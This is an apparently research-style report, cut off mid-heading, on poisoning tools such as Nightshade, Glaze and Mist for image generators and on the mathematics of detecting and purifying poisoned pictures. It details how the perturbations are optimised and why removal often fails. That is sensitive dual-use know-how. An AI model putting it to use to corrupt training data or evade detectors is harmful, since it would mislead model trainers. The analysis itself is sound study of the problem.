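# Recovering clean images from poisoned ones without the originals

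## How an image is poisoned and what recovering it would mean

Image poisoning means altering pictures before putting them online so that a machine-learning model trained on them learns something false. People barely notice the change. The best-known users of poisoning are artists who do not want companies or hobbyists to train image generators on their work. The best-known tools are Glaze and Nightshade, both from the University of Chicago.

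A photographer runs a picture of a dog, captioned "a dog running in snow", through Nightshade and posts the altered version, which still looks like a dog. A company collects the picture and its caption from the web and trains an image generator on them. The generator represents the picture with numbers that resemble those for a cat, so it learns to connect the word "dog" with the look of a cat. After it trains on enough such pictures, a user who asks for a dog gets a cat. The company has only the altered picture. Whether it can detect the problem and recover a picture that trains the generator to connect "dog" with dogs depends on how the alteration works and what counts as recovery.

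Researchers give the two parties opposite names. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) calls whoever alters the pictures the attacker and the companies that train models the defenders. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by much the same team, calls the artist the "victim" and the person training the model a "mimic". *Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023), which describes a tool similar to Glaze, refers to "infringers", while *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), which reports ways around such tools, calls their makers "defense developers". These labels favor one side and make it easy to misread a success rate. This report instead uses "poisoner" for whoever alters pictures before publication so that models learn badly from them, and "trainer" for whoever collects pictures and trains a model on them. If x is the original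 picture and δ (delta) is the small change, or perturbation, that the poisoner adds, then the trainer sees only y = x + δ.

### Where the poison acts

Nightshade and similar methods mainly target latent diffusion models, the design that underlies the Stable Diffusion family of image generators. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design. Such a model has two parts, trained one after the other. The first is an autoencoder. Its encoder E compresses a picture x into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent z = E(x), and its decoder turns the latent back into a close copy of the original picture. With a reduction factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells.

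The second part, the denoiser, learns to produce new latents. During training the computer adds random noise ε to a latent, more or less of it depending on a time step t, and the denoiser has to predict that noise from the noisy latent z_t and the caption c. Training adjusts the denoiser to make the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

as small as possible, where ε_θ is the denoiser's prediction. The caption enters through cross-attention, a mechanism that ties regions of the latent to words. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes it step by step under the guidance of the user's prompt, and decodes the result into pixels.

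So the denoiser receives only the encoder's output E(x), never the pixels of the training picture x. A poisoner who changes E(x) greatly while barely changing x has therefore changed the training example. Numerical descriptions like E(x) are called features, the space they lie in is feature space, and a network that computes them is a feature extractor. In Rombach and colleagues' design, one autoencoder, trained once, can serve many generators, which they count as an advantage. This also helps the poisoner, who can often download the same encoder that the trainer will use.

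Trainers use pictures in two ways. In base-model training, a company trains a general generator on a very large collection. Shan and colleagues put the training of the first version of Stable Diffusion at 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about $600,000. Because training is so expensive, companies commonly update an existing model with new pictures instead of starting again. In personalization, someone fine-tunes a finished generator on a few pictures to copy a style, a person or an object. In the Glaze paper, Shan and colleagues report that as few as 20 works by one artist are enough and that the fine-tuning takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap consumer graphics card.

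### Nightshade, step by step

Shan and colleagues observed that poisoned pictures have to outweigh only the clean pictures of one concept, so a few hundred may be enough to affect a base model trained on hundreds of millions. In LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used collection of 600 million captioned pictures, about 0.1% are associated with the word "dog". More than 92% of the concepts they counted had fewer than 240,000 pictures each, or 0.04% of the collection.

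They first tried a crude attack, pairing captions about dogs with pictures of cats and adding the pairs to the training data. Between 500 and 1,000 pairs corrupted the concept, but people can easily see the mismatch, and software that scores how well a caption fits its picture catches most of the pairs. Nightshade hides the mismatch in the picture's features, which resemble those of a cat even though the picture shows a dog and the caption mentions one.

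The procedure has three steps.

1. *Captions.* The poisoner starts from a large stock of ordinary captioned pictures related to dogs. A text encoder, which turns sentences into vectors, gives the similarity between each caption and the concept "dog". The poisoner keeps the 5,000 closest captions and draws the number needed from them at random. Captions that centre on the dog give a stronger training signal than captions that mention one in passing, and the random draw makes it harder for a trainer to repeat the selection.

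2. *Anchor images.* The poisoner asks an open generator for "a photo of cat" as many times as there are captions. These generated cats serve as targets. Real photographs of cats vary in pose, lighting and background, so their effects on the model partly cancel. Generated ones are close to the model's own idea of a typical cat, and they all pull in much the same direction.

3. *Perturbation.* For each caption the poisoner takes the dog picture x that belongs to it, picks an anchor a, and lets an optimizer search for the δ that minimizes

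‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x + δ) − 0.07, 0).

F is the feature extractor of a generator the poisoner can access. The left-hand term is the distance in feature space between the altered dog and the generated cat. The right-hand term limits how visible the change is, and α sets its weight. The search takes 500 steps, or about a minute and a half per picture on one graphics card.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures how different two pictures look to people. Comparing pixels does this badly. For example, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blur makes a large difference to a viewer but a small one to the pixel distance. They found that the internal activations of image-recognition networks track human judgment much better, and they tuned the measure on 484,000 human judgments.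 As *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes it, the computation feeds both pictures through such a network, takes the activations at several layers, scales them with learned weights, measures the differences, averages these over the picture and adds up the layers. Identical pictures score zero. More than 92% of the artists whom Shan and colleagues surveyed for Glaze would post pictures altered at an LPIPS limit of 0.05, whereas changes at 0.2 were clearly visible.

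The penalty is zero up to 0.07, so the optimizer will tend to use the whole allowance to move the features. Above 0.07, the penalty rises in proportion to the excess. The limit is therefore soft, and it applies to the change people see without directly bounding the change to any single pixel.

### What Nightshade achieved in tests

Shan and colleagues tested four generators on 121 concepts (91 everyday objects and 30 art styles). They trained one latent diffusion model from scratch on 1 million captioned pictures. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, were already trained models from 2022 and 2023, which they updated with 100,000 new pictures each (an appendix gives 50,000). They generated 1,000 pictures of the concept with each poisoned model and measured the share that an automatic classifier assigned to something else. For the clean models this share was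 below 8%. They also had 185 people rate a sample of the pictures.

With 50 poisoned pictures per concept, 70–80% of the outputs were wrong, and with 200, more than 84% were. At around 100, the destination concept was plainly visible in the output of Stable Diffusion XL. Poisoning a concept in that model with 100 pictures also damaged its closest relatives (for "dog", words like "puppy" and "husky"), whose error rate averaged 76%, while the rate for unrelated concepts stayed at 5%. A Stable Diffusion 2 model trained on 500 poisoned pictures still failed 84% of the time after further training on 200,000 clean ones.

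Poisoners cannot always know which model a trainer will use, so the team computed the perturbation with one of the four generators and trained a different one on 200 poisoned pictures. The success rate ranged from 72% to 90% across pairings, compared with 87–96% when both sides used the same model. Different generators evidently use similar features to represent a concept such as "cat".

It is less clear how far the results apply to a commercial base model. In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed for over 90% success rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, at about 2% of that number. That model had on average 2,260 such pictures per concept, so 2% is only about 45. The finished models had learned each concept from around 986,000. If the 2% rule held for training from scratch at that size, a poisoner would need some 20,000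 pictures for a single concept. Shan and colleagues did not test this. Their figure of about 100 for large models comes from updates, where the poisoned pictures are added after the main training, alongside only 100,000 new pictures. Such a small update is realistic, but it is the favourable case for the poisoner.

### Glaze and Mist

Glaze and Mist use the same kind of perturbation against a different trainer, one who personalizes a generator on a single artist's work. Shan and colleagues designed Glaze to hide an artist's style. The software picks a target style at a moderate distance from the artist's own and has a generator repaint the artwork in it, keeping the subject and layout. It then computes a δ, within an LPIPS limit of 0.05, that brings the original's features close to those of the repainted version. Because the two pictures differ mainly in style, δ mainly changes the features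 that encode style. A generator fine-tuned on such pictures produces work in something like the target style, or an incoherent blend.

The Glaze team asked artists to rate whether the protection succeeded. When the trainer fine-tuned a model on treated works by four current artists, the raters judged the protection successful in 94.3% of ratings, compared with 4.6% for untreated works. They could rate it successful either because the generated picture had the wrong style or because it was too poor to use.

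Mist, by Liang and Wu, combines two aims. It looks for the δ that maximizes

w · L(x + δ) − ‖E(target) − E(x + δ)‖,

where L is the denoiser's prediction error from the training formula above and w a weight. Raising L makes the picture hard for the denoiser to fit. This term comes from the pair's earlier work with colleagues, *Adversarial Example Does Good* (2023). The other term pulls the picture's latent towards that of a fixed target, by default a dense pattern of the word "MIST". In place of LPIPS, Liang and Wu cap the change to each pixel value at 17 steps out of 255. They aimed at three uses: DreamBooth, a personalization method that retrains the denoiser; textual inversion, which leaves the model alone and learns a new "word" for the style; and image-to-image editing, which involves no training.

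Shan and colleagues write that Glaze and Mist are meant to disrupt fine-tuning on 10 to 20 pictures, most or all of which the artist has treated, whereas Nightshade has to work against a large number of clean pictures from other people. The assumption that most of the pictures are treated is a little too strict for Glaze, since 87.2% of artists still rated it successful when only a quarter of an artist's works had been treated. But the tools can't replace each other. When the team used Glaze's method to corrupt a concept in a base model, it needed 800 pictures, hardly better than mismatched captions. And when Nightshade was first released, the University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* page advised artists whose style others might copy not to post pictures treated with Nightshade alone.

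### The older idea behind them

The method is older than these generators. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used it on classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories. They called it feature collision. The poisoner takes a base picture b, say of a dog, and a target picture t, say of a particular fish, and computes the poison p as the picture z that minimizes

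‖f(z) − f(t)‖² + β‖z − b‖².

The result looks like the dog but has nearly the features of the fish. A human labeller calls it a dog, and the label looks correct, so the method is called "clean-label" poisoning. As the classifier learns to label the image a dog, its boundary between the two categories shifts, and the fish ends up on the dog side. Nightshade's formula has the same two parts, but it uses LPIPS instead of pixel distance and a whole concept instead of one fish. Fawkes, which came between the two methods, altered photographs of faces in a similar way to mislead face recognition. *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (Shan, 2025) presents Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade as a single line of work.

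The 2018 experiments also show when feature collision is weak. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network, one poisoned picture was enough in all 1,099 trials. They caution that this setting was easy, with more adjustable weights (2,048) than training pictures (1,801). When they retrained every layer of a different, smaller network, a single poisoned picture failed because changes in the early layers moved its features back among those of its own category. It then took about 50 poisoned pictures to reach success rates of up to 60%. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) points out that a collision computed for one extractor may not be a collision in another, so the poisoner also depends on guessing the extractor.

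Latent diffusion largely removes the first of these difficulties. Liang and Wu note that most personalization methods leave the encoder unchanged, probably because retraining it could disturb the latent space that the denoiser has learned. The features of a poisoned picture then stay where the poisoner put them. Their test with DreamBooth fits this. They scored how many generated pictures resembled the source paintings. The score was 0.88 without poison, 0.26 with the encoder term alone, and 0.38 with the denoiser term alone. After the trainer cropped and resized the pictures, the score rose to 0.58 for the encoder term and 0.96 for the denoiser term, so the denoiser term had stopped working. The test used only Van Gogh paintings and 50 generated pictures per setting, so I would not rely on the exact figures.

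### Two standards of recovery

A trainer who wants to undo the perturbation can aim for pixel recovery or functional recovery. Pixel recovery means restoring the original's pixel values, or getting very close to them. Since x = y − δ, this amounts to finding δ. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, define purification, the processing of a picture to remove the poison, as estimating the perturbation and subtracting it to get close to the original. Functional recovery means producing a picture that trains a model about as well as the original would. To test it, a researcher trains the same model once on the recovered pictures and once on the originals, then compares the outputs.

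Perfect pixel recovery guarantees functional recovery, but near-perfect pixel recovery may not. The poisoned picture is already very close to the original by any measure of appearance, yet a model trained on it still learns "cat". A purification that halves the remaining difference achieves little if the half that is left still moves the features. The distance that matters for training is between E(x̂) and E(x), where x̂ is the recovered picture, and it can be large even when the pixel distance is small.

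Conversely, functional recovery can succeed where pixel recovery fails badly. Suppose a purification redraws the dog's fur and moves almost every hair. A base model that learns "dog" from thousands of pictures will learn it just as well. But when someone copies a painter's style from 20 works, the model is supposed to learn brushwork and texture, so a purification that invents plausible brushwork may spoil the copy. The functional standard is therefore stricter for personalization than for base-model training. It also covers the quality of the model's output. When Shan and colleagues added noise to treated artworks, the models trained on them learned to produce noisy pictures, and artists counted that as a success for Glaze.

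Checking pixel recovery requires the original image, which researchers have in an experiment but a trainer does not have in practice. A trainer can partly check the other standard by looking at what a model produces after training, though this is better for judging a whole set of pictures than any one of them. Cleaning most of the poisoned pictures may not be enough, because a purification that cleans 200 out of 300 leaves 100, about as many as Nightshade needed in the tests on updated models.

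### Detecting, restoring and training safely

Recovery is only one of a trainer's options. Martin and colleagues distinguish detection, which is deciding whether a picture carries a perturbation, from purification, which is trying to remove it. A trainer who detects a perturbation can discard the picture, which protects the model without recovering the clean image. That would be a good outcome for many artists. Shan and colleagues point out that if trainers could reliably detect Nightshade pictures, the perturbation would work as a "do-not-train" mark. A trainer can also purify without detecting, by running every picture through the same process and accepting whatever damage this does to the clean ones.

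Another option is to leave the pictures as they are and change the training. The Glaze team tried a version of this against its own tool. They retrained the feature extractor on treated artworks so that it would respond less to the perturbation, then fine-tuned the generator as before. The target style faded from the output, but the pictures became worse, and artists still rated the protection successful more than 88.7% of the time. For Nightshade, Shan and colleagues replaced all the captions with software-written ones, which lowered the attack's success rate by less than 6%. Both trials come from the makers of the tools, who had little incentive to find the best countermeasure, so they show only that particular methods failed. A trainer who found a way to teach a model "dog" correctly from poisoned pictures would solve the practical problem without knowing what the original photographs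 looked like.

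## What mathematics says about recovery without the original

A trainer who had the original picture x could subtract it from the published picture y to find the perturbation, δ = y − x. With only y, the equation y = x + δ has two unknowns, and any picture x solves it when δ is y − x. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022) study the same equation for pictures altered to fool classifiers in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, and they concede that the problem might look impossible for this reason. Mathematicians call working back from a result to its causes an inverse problem. This one has no unique answer until the trainer adds assumptions about what ordinary pictures look like (an image prior) or what perturbations look like.

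Knowing that the perturbation is small is not enough to identify the original. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers, each usually a whole number from 0 to 255. If the trainer knows only that no number has changed by more than 4, each original value could be any of up to nine, so there are up to 9^786,432 possible originals, a number with about 750,000 digits. Most of them look like y with faint static added, and an image prior would rule those out, but it would leave the ones that differ from y in the way one ordinary picture differs from another.

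### A Gaussian example in two frequency bands

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that run from light to dark across the whole frame to fine ones the width of a hair. Each pattern has a coefficient, a number for how strongly it is present, and a frequency band is a group of patterns of similar fineness. Suppose that in some band the picture's coefficient x varies from picture to picture around zero with variance σ_x², and the perturbation's coefficient δ varies with variance σ_δ². Suppose also that both follow the Gaussian bell curve and are independent of each other. The trainer sees y = x + δ. The estimate with the smallest mean squared error is then

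x̂ = σ_x² / (σ_x² + σ_δ²) · y,

and its error is σ_x²σ_δ² / (σ_x² + σ_δ²). A trainer who leaves the picture alone has an error of σ_δ².

If the picture and the perturbation both have variance 4 in a band of fine detail, the best estimate keeps half of y and cuts the error from 4 to 2. Half of the remaining error is leftover perturbation, and the other half is real detail that the estimate removed. If the picture's variance is 400 in a band of broad patterns and the perturbation's is still 4, the best estimate keeps 99% of y, and the error falls only from 4 to 3.96. No method can do better under these assumptions. Picture coefficients in this band are typically around 20 and perturbations around 2, so a trainer who observes 21 has almost no way of knowing whether the original was 19 or 23.

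A perturbation is therefore hardest to remove where pictures vary most. Random static spreads evenly over all the bands, so it stands out in those where ordinary pictures contain almost nothing. If the picture's variance in a band were 0.04, the best estimate would cut the error from 4 to about 0.04. A change that resembles picture content doesn't stand out in any band. This is a problem for the trainer, because a poisoner who wants an encoder to mistake a dog for a cat has to alter the features the encoder responds to, and those presumably vary between ordinary pictures.

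Martin and colleagues found some evidence that the real tools behave this way. Clean pictures had most of their energy in broad patterns, with a smooth decline towards fine detail. Glaze and Nightshade added energy in directions where each picture was already strong, and both raised the energy of the broadest patterns as well as the fine ones. The evidence is thin, since they ran this analysis on only 42 illustrations and 3D renderings and showed examples from only a few. They also found the changes regular enough for a trained program to detect many of them, which one would not expect from the Gaussian example.

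The example wrongly assumes that δ is independent of x. Glaze and Nightshade compute δ from x, and this dependence can help the trainer a great deal. Suppose that in the broad band a tool always adds a tenth of the picture's coefficient, so that δ = 0.1x. The variances are still 400 and 4, but now y = 1.1x, and dividing by 1.1 gives the original exactly. If the tool instead adds or subtracts a tenth with equal probability, the trainer has two candidates, y/1.1 and y/0.9, and little basis for choosing between them. So 3.96 is the limit for a trainer who knows only how large pictures and perturbations tend to be in each band. A trainer who knows the tool's rule can do better, by an amount that depends on how much of the rule is random.

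### Assumptions that make exact recovery possible

Thaker and colleagues worked out one set of conditions under which y has a single correct decomposition. They collect example pictures in a table, or dictionary, D_s, grouped by category. A second dictionary, D_a, holds perturbations computed on those example pictures, grouped by category and by type of attack. They assume that a new clean picture is a mixture of entries from very few groups of D_s, and that its perturbation is a mixture from very few groups of D_a. They then search for the mixtures c_s and c_a that satisfy

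y = D_s c_s + D_a c_a

while drawing on as few groups as possible. In practice they minimize the summed lengths of the group coefficients, which has much the same effect and is easier to compute. The correct picture and perturbation come out if the two dictionaries meet certain geometric conditions, which concern how densely the entries cover the possibilities and what angles they form.

The assumption about perturbations is reasonable for many classifiers because they are piecewise linear, meaning that they act like a simple linear formula within a small region of picture space. The perturbation that fools such a classifier on a new picture is then a combination of those that fool it on example pictures from the same region. The assumption about pictures is harder to meet. Thaker and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits and faces, where a few examples capture much of the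 variety in each category. Photographs of dogs from the web, or a painter's collected works, are far more varied. The trainer would also need example perturbations of the right kind, which requires knowing the tool and the network behind it.

In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) set out to estimate the perturbation δ from the altered picture alone. They warn that a method trained only to remove noise may reach a low reconstruction error while its estimate of δ hardly reproduces the true perturbation's effect on a classifier. They therefore also required the estimate to reproduce that effect.

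### Testing candidate originals

A trainer who has the poisoning software can use it to check guesses. Call the software T, and let s stand for the settings the poisoner fixed before running it, such as the strength, the target picture, the feature extractor and the random seed (the number from which a program derives its random choices). If T always gives the same output for the same input and settings, the trainer can compute T(x′, s) for a candidate x′ and compare the result with y. A mismatch rules out x′ as the original, while a match shows that x′ would have produced y. This check does not depend on how closely the perturbation resembles picture content, so the Gaussian limit does not rule out pixel recovery once the tool is known.

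Such repeatability is realistic. Martin and colleagues ran the public versions of Glaze and Nightshade with fixed seeds and describe the process as deterministic. But they chose the seeds themselves, which a trainer who finds a picture on the web cannot do.

A match is also weaker proof than it appears, because different pictures can produce the same output. Suppose Nightshade has moved a dog picture's features all the way to those of its target cat. If someone runs the software again on the poisoned picture with the same target, the optimizer has nothing to improve, and the picture comes out unchanged. Then T(x, s) = y and T(y, s) = y, so the poisoned picture passes the test as its own original. A trainer could rule out that case because the features of y do not fit the caption, but there may be intermediate cases that are harder to rule out.

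Finding a candidate worth testing is the larger difficulty. Nobody can test all 9^786,432 candidates, especially when Nightshade takes a minute and a half for each. The trainer needs a method that starts close to the original and improves its guess, which again requires good assumptions about pictures.

Unknown settings multiply the number of checks needed. Shan and colleagues let the poisoner steer "dog" towards any unrelated concept, and they count 22,833 valid English words in the captions of the LAION-Aesthetic collection. Checking one candidate original against one target picture for each of those words would take about 24 days on one graphics card. One target picture per word is also far too few, because a generator produces a different picture of a cat for every seed, and the poisoner may use any open model to generate the picture and any open model to compute the features. Even if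 T never sends two pictures to the same output under fixed settings, up to a million different originals may fit y if s could have taken a million values.

Finally, many websites compress or resize uploaded pictures. The trainer then has to accept approximate matches, so more wrong candidates will pass. A trainer can still exploit a tool's repeatability in other ways, for instance by running the tool on thousands of other pictures and learning from the pairs of clean and poisoned versions.

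### What added noise can guarantee

Another idea makes no use of the tool. The trainer buries the perturbation in random noise and then has a generative model remove the noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed this to protect classifiers and called it DiffPure. It replaces the altered picture by

√α · y + √(1 − α) · ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise grows. A diffusion model then works back from this noisy picture to a clean-looking one.

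Nie and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about the distributions of clean and altered pictures. When both receive the same amount of noise, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them falls steadily as that amount grows. The divergence measures how much evidence an average observation gives about which distribution it came from, and it is zero only when the two are identical.

The theorem gives no rate for the fall in divergence, so adding noise could erase the dog before it removes the perturbation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes the same problem in choosing a noise level, since too much noise can remove the picture's content and too little cannot remove the perturbation.

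A second theorem by Nie and colleagues concerns the distance between the purified picture x̂ and the original. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂,

where γ grows with the amount of noise and C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. The right-hand side is smallest when γ = 0, that is, when the trainer adds no noise and does nothing. It then equals ‖δ‖, the distance the trainer started with. So the bound limits the damage from purification, but it can never show that purification brings a picture closer to its original.

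Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, supply the missing rate. They study watermarks, hidden marks that identify a picture's source, but their argument covers any small change. Let Δ be the length of the change, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared values, and add independent noise of standard deviation σ to every value. Now give an observer both versions, x and x + δ, and ask which of them lies under the noise. This is as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on Δ/σ, each with standard deviation 1. An observer who raises a false alarm with probability a must miss the change with probability at least

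Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − Δ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian number falls below z.

The proof is mostly geometry. The two noisy versions form round clouds of the same shape around x and x + δ. They differ only along the line joining the two centres, so the problem reduces to one dimension, with centres Δ apart and a spread of σ. A generative model that then restores the noisy picture cannot add information about which version lay underneath, so the limit also holds for the restored picture. In Zhao and colleagues' example, σ is 1.16 times Δ, and even the best possible test is wrong about a third of the time if it balances the two kinds of error.

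For poisoned pictures the numbers look very different. Put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and take a change whose root-mean-square size is 4/255, or about 0.016 per value. Over the 786,432 values of a 512 by 512 colour picture, its length is

Δ = (4/255) · √786,432 ≈ 13.9.

Noise of σ = 0.1 is plainly visible as grain and is more than six times as large as the change at a typical value. But Δ/σ is 139, so the centres of the two bell curves are 139 standard deviations apart and the curves hardly overlap. An observer who knows δ and puts the threshold halfway between the centres will be wrong less than once in 10^1000 attempts. Each value contributes only about 0.16 standard deviations of evidence, but the total grows in proportion to the square root of the number of values. To reduce Δ/σ to 1, the trainer would need noise of σ = 13.9 per value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white),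 and that would destroy the picture.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that the restored picture stays close to the original, but this guarantee fails at the same point. If a denoiser has probability f of failing to restore a noisy clean picture to within some distance of the original, then its probability of failing to restore the noisy altered picture to within the same distance is at most e^{(Δ/σ)²} · √f. With Δ/σ = 1 and f = 1 in 10,000, that is under 3%. With Δ/σ = 139, the exponential factor has more than 8,000 digits, and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound by Nie and colleagues is also too loose to be useful. At this noise level, its middle term alone is at least 125, nine times the length of the perturbation the trainer wanted to remove.

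The trainer can improve the odds by converting the picture into another representation before adding the noise. Zhao and colleagues account for this with a factor L, the length of the change after conversion divided by its length before. The ratio in the formula then becomes LΔ/σ. If a watermark sits only in the last digit of each pixel value, rounding that digit away makes L zero. If the conversion keeps only the few directions in which natural pictures vary, a random change loses most of its length.

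Purifying poisoned pictures in latent space can backfire. Zhao and colleagues point out that L may be far above 1 for a neural encoder if someone designs the perturbation to disturb that encoder, and that such a perturbation would better resist removal through the encoder. Glaze, Nightshade and Mist all design their perturbations this way. A trainer who purifies in the latent space of the encoder that the poisoner targeted may be adding noise where the perturbation is strongest. Zhao and colleagues add that the perturbation loses this advantage against removal methods that do not use neural encoders.

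None of this proves that moderate noise fails. The formula describes the best possible test for someone who knows x and δ, and a generator that trains on the picture has access to neither. Real detectors can perform much worse than that test. In the illustration above, the watermark reader did worse than the formula's limit. In experiments on four watermarking schemes, Zhao and colleagues removed three of the marks more than 99% of the time. Purification can evidently succeed where the bound does not guarantee it, so its success needs another explanation.

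### Purification without getting closer to the original

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found evidence against the obvious explanation, that a diffusion model moves an altered picture back towards the original. They altered small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, so that a classifier mislabelled them, then purified them with a diffusion model. Purification increased the distance to the originals from 1.08 to 3.64 and reduced structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, from 0.965 to 0.796. The changes were in the same direction for other ways of running the diffusion model, other attacks and larger photographs.

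They also tested whether purification helps by making altered pictures as a group more like clean ones, as Nie and colleagues' first theorem suggests. Purification did bring the two groups closer by a common statistical measure, but the methods and settings that brought them closest did not consistently protect the classifier best.

Liu and Wei instead found contraction, meaning that purification brings similar images closer together. A diffusion model makes random choices as it works, and they held these fixed while purifying many slightly different versions of one photograph. The versions' average distance from their common centre fell from 1.00 to 0.24. So the original x and the altered version x + δ both move a long way from where they were, but they become nearly the same new picture.

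A Gaussian model shows where the contraction comes from. Suppose each step moves a picture a little towards more probable pictures. Along a direction in which pictures have variance v, a step of size h multiplies any deviation by

1 − h/v.

With h = 2, a deviation along a direction of variance 4 shrinks by half, while one along a direction of variance 400 keeps 99.5% of its size. As with the two frequency bands, purification shrinks changes that ordinary pictures do not show and leaves those that could pass for picture content. Liu and Wei found the same tendency in real diffusion models and traced most of the shrinkage to the restoring stage. The noising stage alone leaves about 90% of a deviation, and purification protected classifiers substantially only when less than about 30% remained.

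It is uncertain how far this applies to Glaze and Nightshade. Liu and Wei studied perturbations made to fool a classifier and diffusion models that work directly on pixels, and they leave latent diffusion models to future work. If a poisoning tool's changes run mainly along directions in which pictures vary, contraction will not shrink them, and Martin and colleagues' findings about frequencies suggest that this may be the case. But frequency bands describe a change only crudely. A change can have the same frequencies as ordinary fur or brushwork but arrange them in a pattern found in neither, and a good model of pictures would shrink it.

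### Why the difficulty of detection does not protect a published picture

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives the best-known mathematical result on how hard it is to detect poisoned pictures. It concerns detectors that classify pictures but may refuse to answer. A detector is robust at distance ε if it labels a clean picture x correctly and, for every altered picture within distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the picture. Tramèr proves that anyone who has such a detector can build an ordinary classifier that always answers and is just as reliable at distance ε/2.

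The construction first runs the detector on a picture y within ε/2 of the unknown original x. If the detector labels y, the construction uses that label. If the detector rejects y, the construction searches all pictures within ε/2 of y for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives that picture. The search must succeed, because x itself lies in that range and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, so the detector, having accepted it, must have labelled it correctly. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

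The classifier is hopelessly slow because it must search an enormous space, but it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers have been held back more by a lack of data than of computing power, so a claim of very robust detection deserves the same suspicion as a claim of very robust classification. Of the 14 published detectors he examined, 12 reported results that implied classifiers far better than any then known. One claimed 75% accuracy at a distance where the implied classifier would also have to score 75%, but the best real one scored 30%.

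The result does not carry over to a picture that is already online. Robustness in Tramèr's sense is a worst-case property. The detector's score is the average, over clean pictures x, of

max over all x̂ within ε of x: 1 if the detector fails on x̂, otherwise 0,

so a single bad x̂ anywhere in the range counts as a failure. A trainer faces only T(x, s), the one altered version that the poisoner published. Its failure rate can never exceed the worst-case rate, as long as T stays within ε, but it can be far lower. A detector that catches every picture from one version of Nightshade and misses every other possible alteration would score terribly in the worst case and serve that trainer perfectly well.

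Tramèr criticized the 14 detectors because most had done well only against a fixed set of attacks, yet their makers claimed protection against all attacks. Generalizing that way is a mistake for someone who must face a new attacker every day. But a trainer with a collection of old pictures only has to handle a fixed set of attacks, because those pictures were poisoned before the detector existed. The theorem becomes relevant again when the makers of a poisoning tool can study a detector and revise the tool to evade it.

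The proof also has a technical gap when applied to LPIPS, the measure Glaze and Nightshade use to limit visible change. The proof adds two distances of ε/2, which relies on the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. LPIPS adds up squared differences, and squared distances can break that rule. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance is 1 from 0 to 1 and 1 from 1 to 2, but 4 from 0 to 2.

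### Functional recovery and what theory leaves open

Functional recovery gives the trainer much more freedom than pixel recovery. In the band of fine detail, where both variances are 4, suppose the trainer discards the coefficient in y and draws a new one at random from the distribution for ordinary pictures. The mean squared error is then 4 + 4 = 8, twice what it would be if the trainer had left the poison in. This is a bad purification by the pixel standard, but it removes all of the perturbation in that band and leaves detail typical of ordinary pictures. A generative model that repaints texture does something similar, which fits the finding that purified pictures end up further from their originals.

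In the band of broad patterns, however, the variance is 400, so a new draw would give an error of 800 and replace much of what the picture shows. A trainer who is copying a painter's style may need to keep even the fine detail. Functional recovery is easier when the perturbation sits mostly in parts of the picture that the trainer doesn't need.

Removal researchers have largely adopted the functional standard. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) studies a third party who has the published picture but neither x nor δ and wants to edit it with a generator. It measures success by comparing edits of the purified picture with the same edits of the clean original, so a purified picture can differ from the original in many pixels and still pass.

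None of these theorems gives the share of a real tool's perturbation that lies along directions in which pictures vary, and a trainer cannot work it out from y alone. The theorems also don't relate the remaining distance between E(x̂) and E(x) to what a generator learns, so only a training run can show whether a purification worked.

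## Tests of detectors

General filters check whether a picture fits its caption and the rest of the training data, so a trainer can use them without knowing which tool made the poison. If the tool is known, the trainer can instead look for the pattern it leaves in the pixels. In published tests on Nightshade, general filters missed more than half of the poisoned pictures, while a detector trained on the tools' output missed almost none.

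Recall is the share of poisoned pictures that a detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean pictures that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are poisoned. It depends on how common poison is among the pictures tested, so precision can be far lower on the web than in an experiment if poisoned pictures are rarer there.

### A filter built for classifiers

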